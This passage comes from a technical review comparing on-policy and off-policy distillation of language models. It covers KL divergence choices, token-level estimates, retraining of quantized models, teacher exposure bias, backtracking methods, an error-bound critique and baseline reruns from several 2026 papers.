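Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher writes, so it gives the broad student a better score even though 40% of that student's answers are bad. Reverse KL penalizes a student for writing what the teacher would rarely write, but only slightly for dropping answer B. Researchers call these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) bases its theory on forward KL as the objective for off-policy distillation and reverse KL as the objective for on-policy distillation. Comparisons between the two methods therefore usually change both the divergence and the training text.

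The full loss compares the two models over the entire vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of computation for long answers, so current methods usually score only the token the student chose. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this estimate becomes unreliable when the models differ a lot. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, $A_t$ is at most 0.69, but it is −13.1 if the teacher gives that token a probability of one in a million. A few tokens with such large negative values can dominate an update.

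Their method keeps a token in the ordinary loss with probability $\min(\pi_T/\pi_\theta,1)$. For the other tokens, it uses a forward divergence over the teacher's most probable choices, and it lets the student continue from openings that the teacher wrote. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 41.3% accuracy before training, 46.8% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 49.9% with these changes. With the forward divergence alone, accuracy fell to 1.4%.

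### Feedback from final outcomes

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but the feedback is usually one number per answer, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The update has the same form as above, except that every token in an answer gets the same $A$, which measures how much better the answer did than the model's other attempts. Suppose a 1,000-token solution fails because of a wrong sign at token 400. Reinforcement learning makes all 1,000 tokens less likely, and it needs many attempts at similar problems to identify the wrong sign, which a good teacher can do in one reading.

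Dense feedback gives negative scores to correct solutions in a style the teacher rarely uses, because the teacher's tendencies influence every score. A checker that evaluates only the final result accepts these solutions, but it gives no useful signal if the model never succeeds.

### Gains for heavily compressed models

Training a model on its own outputs should help most when a small repair would greatly improve the text it generates, as with compressed models. Quantization compresses a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. Below about three bits per weight, the network is damaged enough to need retraining, normally by teacher forcing with its full-precision version as the teacher.

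Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, found that this retraining restored performance on short answers but not on long ones. Across six versions of three Qwen3 models, the retrained networks kept 86% of full-precision performance on questions that require no generation. They kept 56% to 59% on tasks with answers of about 130 tokens, 27% on MATH-500 (about 410 tokens) and 16% on a competition set with answers of about 3,200 tokens. Harder problems also tend to have longer answers, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to length. But performance fell about equally on school arithmetic and short programs, which need different skills but have answers of similar length.

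Chen and colleagues then added on-policy distillation. The table gives percentages on MATH-500 for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, at 2.79 bits per weight. The first two columns of figures come from 200 of the problems.

| Version | Answers that used up the token limit | Answers ending in repetition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 27 | 12 | 27.2 |
| Quantized, teacher forcing | 95 | 70 | 10.4 |
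| Quantized, then on-policy training | 53 | 17 | 24.2 |

Averaged over four models and two compression levels, the share of full-precision performance rose from 35% to 70% on MATH-500 and from 66% to 91% on HumanEval, a programming test. Continued teacher forcing with the same data and number of updates recovered much less reasoning, so extra training does not explain the gain. The loss also included rewards for correct answers and working code, so the gain does not come from distillation alone. The gain varied between models. Falcon3-1B at 2.79 bits improved only from 16.0% to 19.2% on MATH-500, and its HumanEval score stayed at 20.7%.

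### When the teacher reads text it would not write

On-policy distillation moves the distribution drift from the student to the teacher. The teacher was trained on good text but must judge student drafts that may have gone wrong hundreds of tokens earlier. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this reversed exposure bias, because ordinary exposure bias affects students trained on the teacher's text.

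Their measurements are weak evidence for it. They found that the teacher gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, but this must hold on average for any two different models, because the student sampled those tokens from its own probabilities. They also compared the teacher's predictions after student text with its predictions after its own text, and found that the gap grew as the text got longer. The teacher's predictions would also diverge after two equally good solutions to the same problem.

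*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let the teacher finish answers that the student had begun. The teacher's accuracy dropped rapidly toward the student's as the student's part grew longer, which suggests that the teacher's advice was losing value as well. The paper also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on only part of each answer. Scoring the first 30% of tokens worked about as well as scoring all of them, while scoring the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

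The paper's remedy gives later tokens less weight, according to how much the two models have disagreed so far:

$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<H}|A_k|}.$$

If the teacher and student disagree equally at every token, the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0. After ten training steps with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 49.3% on AIME 2025 with the paper's weights and 42.4% with uniform weights, which is the paper's headline gain of 6.9 points. By the end of training the gain was 1.7 points, so the weights mainly speed up learning.

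Wang, Yan and colleagues have the teacher restart from the sound part of a student's draft instead of continuing from its errors. While the student writes, the teacher rates each reasoning step by the average log-probability it assigns to the step's tokens. A step fails if its rating falls below a threshold, which is lower where the teacher's own predictions are uncertain, so that unusual but sensible steps can pass. When a step fails, the method goes back to the point where the rating dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a new continuation from the text before it. The training example joins the student's flawed draft, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction. The target then fits the prefix, unlike in scheduled sampling.

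A 4-billion-parameter student trained by this method with a 32-billion-parameter teacher averaged 66.6% on mathematics tests. The student averaged 52.8% after ordinary training on the teacher's text, and 59.4% with the best version of a method that immediately replaces the student's rejected steps. The first method roughly matched the best on-policy method in a smaller comparison.

### Does the mismatch grow as L²?

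Wang, Yan and colleagues also state a theorem that, under off-policy training, the total-variation distance between the teacher's and the student's distributions over whole texts can grow as $L^2$, where $L$ is the number of reasoning steps. But the theorem assumes that the per-step distance, averaged over prefixes that the teacher wrote, is at most $\varepsilon$, and this assumption rules out quadratic growth.

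Their proof sums the per-step distances over prefixes that the student wrote. The assumption doesn't limit those distances, so the proof allows them to be as large as possible. Summing over the teacher's prefixes, where the assumption does apply, is equally valid and gives the linear bound of $L\varepsilon$ derived earlier.

The quadratic bound applies to a loss that counts every bad step, not to this distance. The mistake does not affect the experiments.

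### Well-tuned training on the teacher's text

Much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation may come from weak baselines. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) reran four published comparisons in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and, for off-policy training, kept only the teacher's successful answers. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in percentage points.

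| Comparison | Published lead | Lead after the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD (mathematics, code and instructions) | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD (school mathematics) | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD (household tasks in a text game) | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD (mathematics with a code tool) | 6.0 | 0.1 |

On-policy distillation stayed slightly ahead in all four. In three of them, Xie and colleagues tuned both methods on the benchmarks they reported, so the final scores may be a little high.

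Their main experiment was more careful and used separate validation data. They trained specialists by reinforcement learning from a common starting model, then merged the specialists' skills into a student that began from the same model. They compared four methods, ranging from plain training on the teachers' text to full on-policy distillation. With the 8-billion-parameter student, all four recovered between 97% and 99% of the specialists' gains. For every student, the methods differed by at most 4.6 points. On-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours in one setting and 416 in the other, while plain training took 26 and 18. These figures exclude the one-time computation needed to generate the teachers' text.

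Xie and colleagues explain the result with a version of the whole-sequence argument for log loss. The off-policy loss summed over an answer, minus the teacher's entropy, is the forward KL divergence $D$ between the two models' distributions over whole answers, and their success rates differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If $D=0.02$, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, whatever the answer's length. But an average divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, which allows a gap of up to 71 points. The inequality therefore shows that off-policy training can match on-policy training, but does not guarantee it. It also applies to training on the teacher's unfiltered text, while their best recipe used filtered text.

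Better targets on the teacher's text can also reduce drift. A student can learn from the token the teacher wrote (a hard label) or from the teacher's probabilities for all tokens (a soft label). In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026) found that mixing the hard-label and soft-label losses beat soft labels alone, even though the student matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's text. They measured exposure bias as the student's divergence from the teacher on the student's own prefixes minus its divergence on the teacher's prefixes. The mixture reduced exposure bias by more than it increased the divergence on the teacher's prefixes.

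They explain this by dividing prefixes into bridges, where only one token is right and a mistake ruins what follows, and gardens, where many tokens would do. For example, only "2" is acceptable after "7 × 6 = 4", but dozens of words could follow "The weather was". Hard labels concentrate probability on the teacher's token, which helps on bridges, and soft labels preserve variety in gardens. The theory distinguishes the two by how much later loss results from forcing one token and then following the teacher, a quantity similar to recoverability. With unlimited data and a large enough student, hard and soft labels under forward KL would lead to the same model, so the benefit must come from limits on data or capacity. Their methods beat on-policy baselines on reasoning and coding tests at about a tenth of the training cost.

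### How far the teacher is from the student

Xie and colleagues' main experiment gave off-policy training an important advantage because the student could represent each teacher exactly. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found the same pattern. They improved a model by reinforcement learning and then taught its original version to copy it. After training on the improved model's text alone, the original matched it on arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, and on-policy distillation improved neither accuracy nor speed. When the examples came from outside the student's model family, off-policy training fell well short.

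Their explanation does not involve compounding, and it holds even for a horizon of one. Suppose a strong teacher solves a problem in one leap 99 times out of 100 and in small steps once, and the student can only manage small steps. Then only one teacher example in 100 shows a solution the student can learn. In on-policy training, the student writes its own small-step solutions and the teacher scores them. This works only if the teacher prefers the correct solutions among those the student can write. The same student improved from 25.0% to 32.8% on AIME problems with one 7-billion-parameter teacher, but only to 27.1% with another.

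On-policy training is not always better when the teacher is larger, though. When Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter specialist teachers, plain training recovered 92.5% and 99.3% of the teachers' gains in the two settings, while on-policy distillation recovered only 77.4% and 73.3%. But plain training also lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks more, by 9.2 and 14.8 points compared with 2.3 and 3.3. Both results may occur because on-policy training changes the student less. In the position-bias paper's experiment, it reduced the student's divergence from the teacher by only about 20%.

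Zhao and colleagues tested a compromise on 17 pairs of models. The student writes its answers once, before training, and the teacher scores them once. Training then reuses these answers, although $A_t$ still changes as the student improves. This method beat full on-policy distillation on 14 pairs and came within 2.6 points on the other three. On a pair with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, it reached 57.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.9% for on-policy distillation and 18.3% before training. It also beat training on the teacher's text on both pairs where they compared the two, so some exposure to the student's own writing helped.

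Fixed answers had the largest advantage when the student and teacher were least alike. Zhao and colleagues measured similarity as the share of tokens that the two models' 64 most probable choices had in common, averaged over the student's first answers. This overlap had a correlation of −0.73 with the gain from fixed answers. At an overlap of 62.5%, fixed answers did clearly better, and at 89.3% the two methods tied at 74.1%. When the models were dissimilar, fresh rollouts tended to grow longer and move further from what the teacher would write.

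Zhao and colleagues also found that, for the same number of tokens, scoring whole answers taught the student more than scoring only their openings. This seems to contradict the position-bias result, but their fixed answers were shorter than rollouts become during on-policy training, so the later parts had probably drifted less.

Fresh rollouts are therefore most promising when the teacher is similar enough to the student to judge its text, but the student cannot match the teacher exactly. The heavily compressed models probably meet both conditions, because the teacher is usually the same network at full precision, which a network with fewer than three bits per weight cannot reproduce. The merged specialists meet only the first condition, and for them the extra computation brought almost no improvement.
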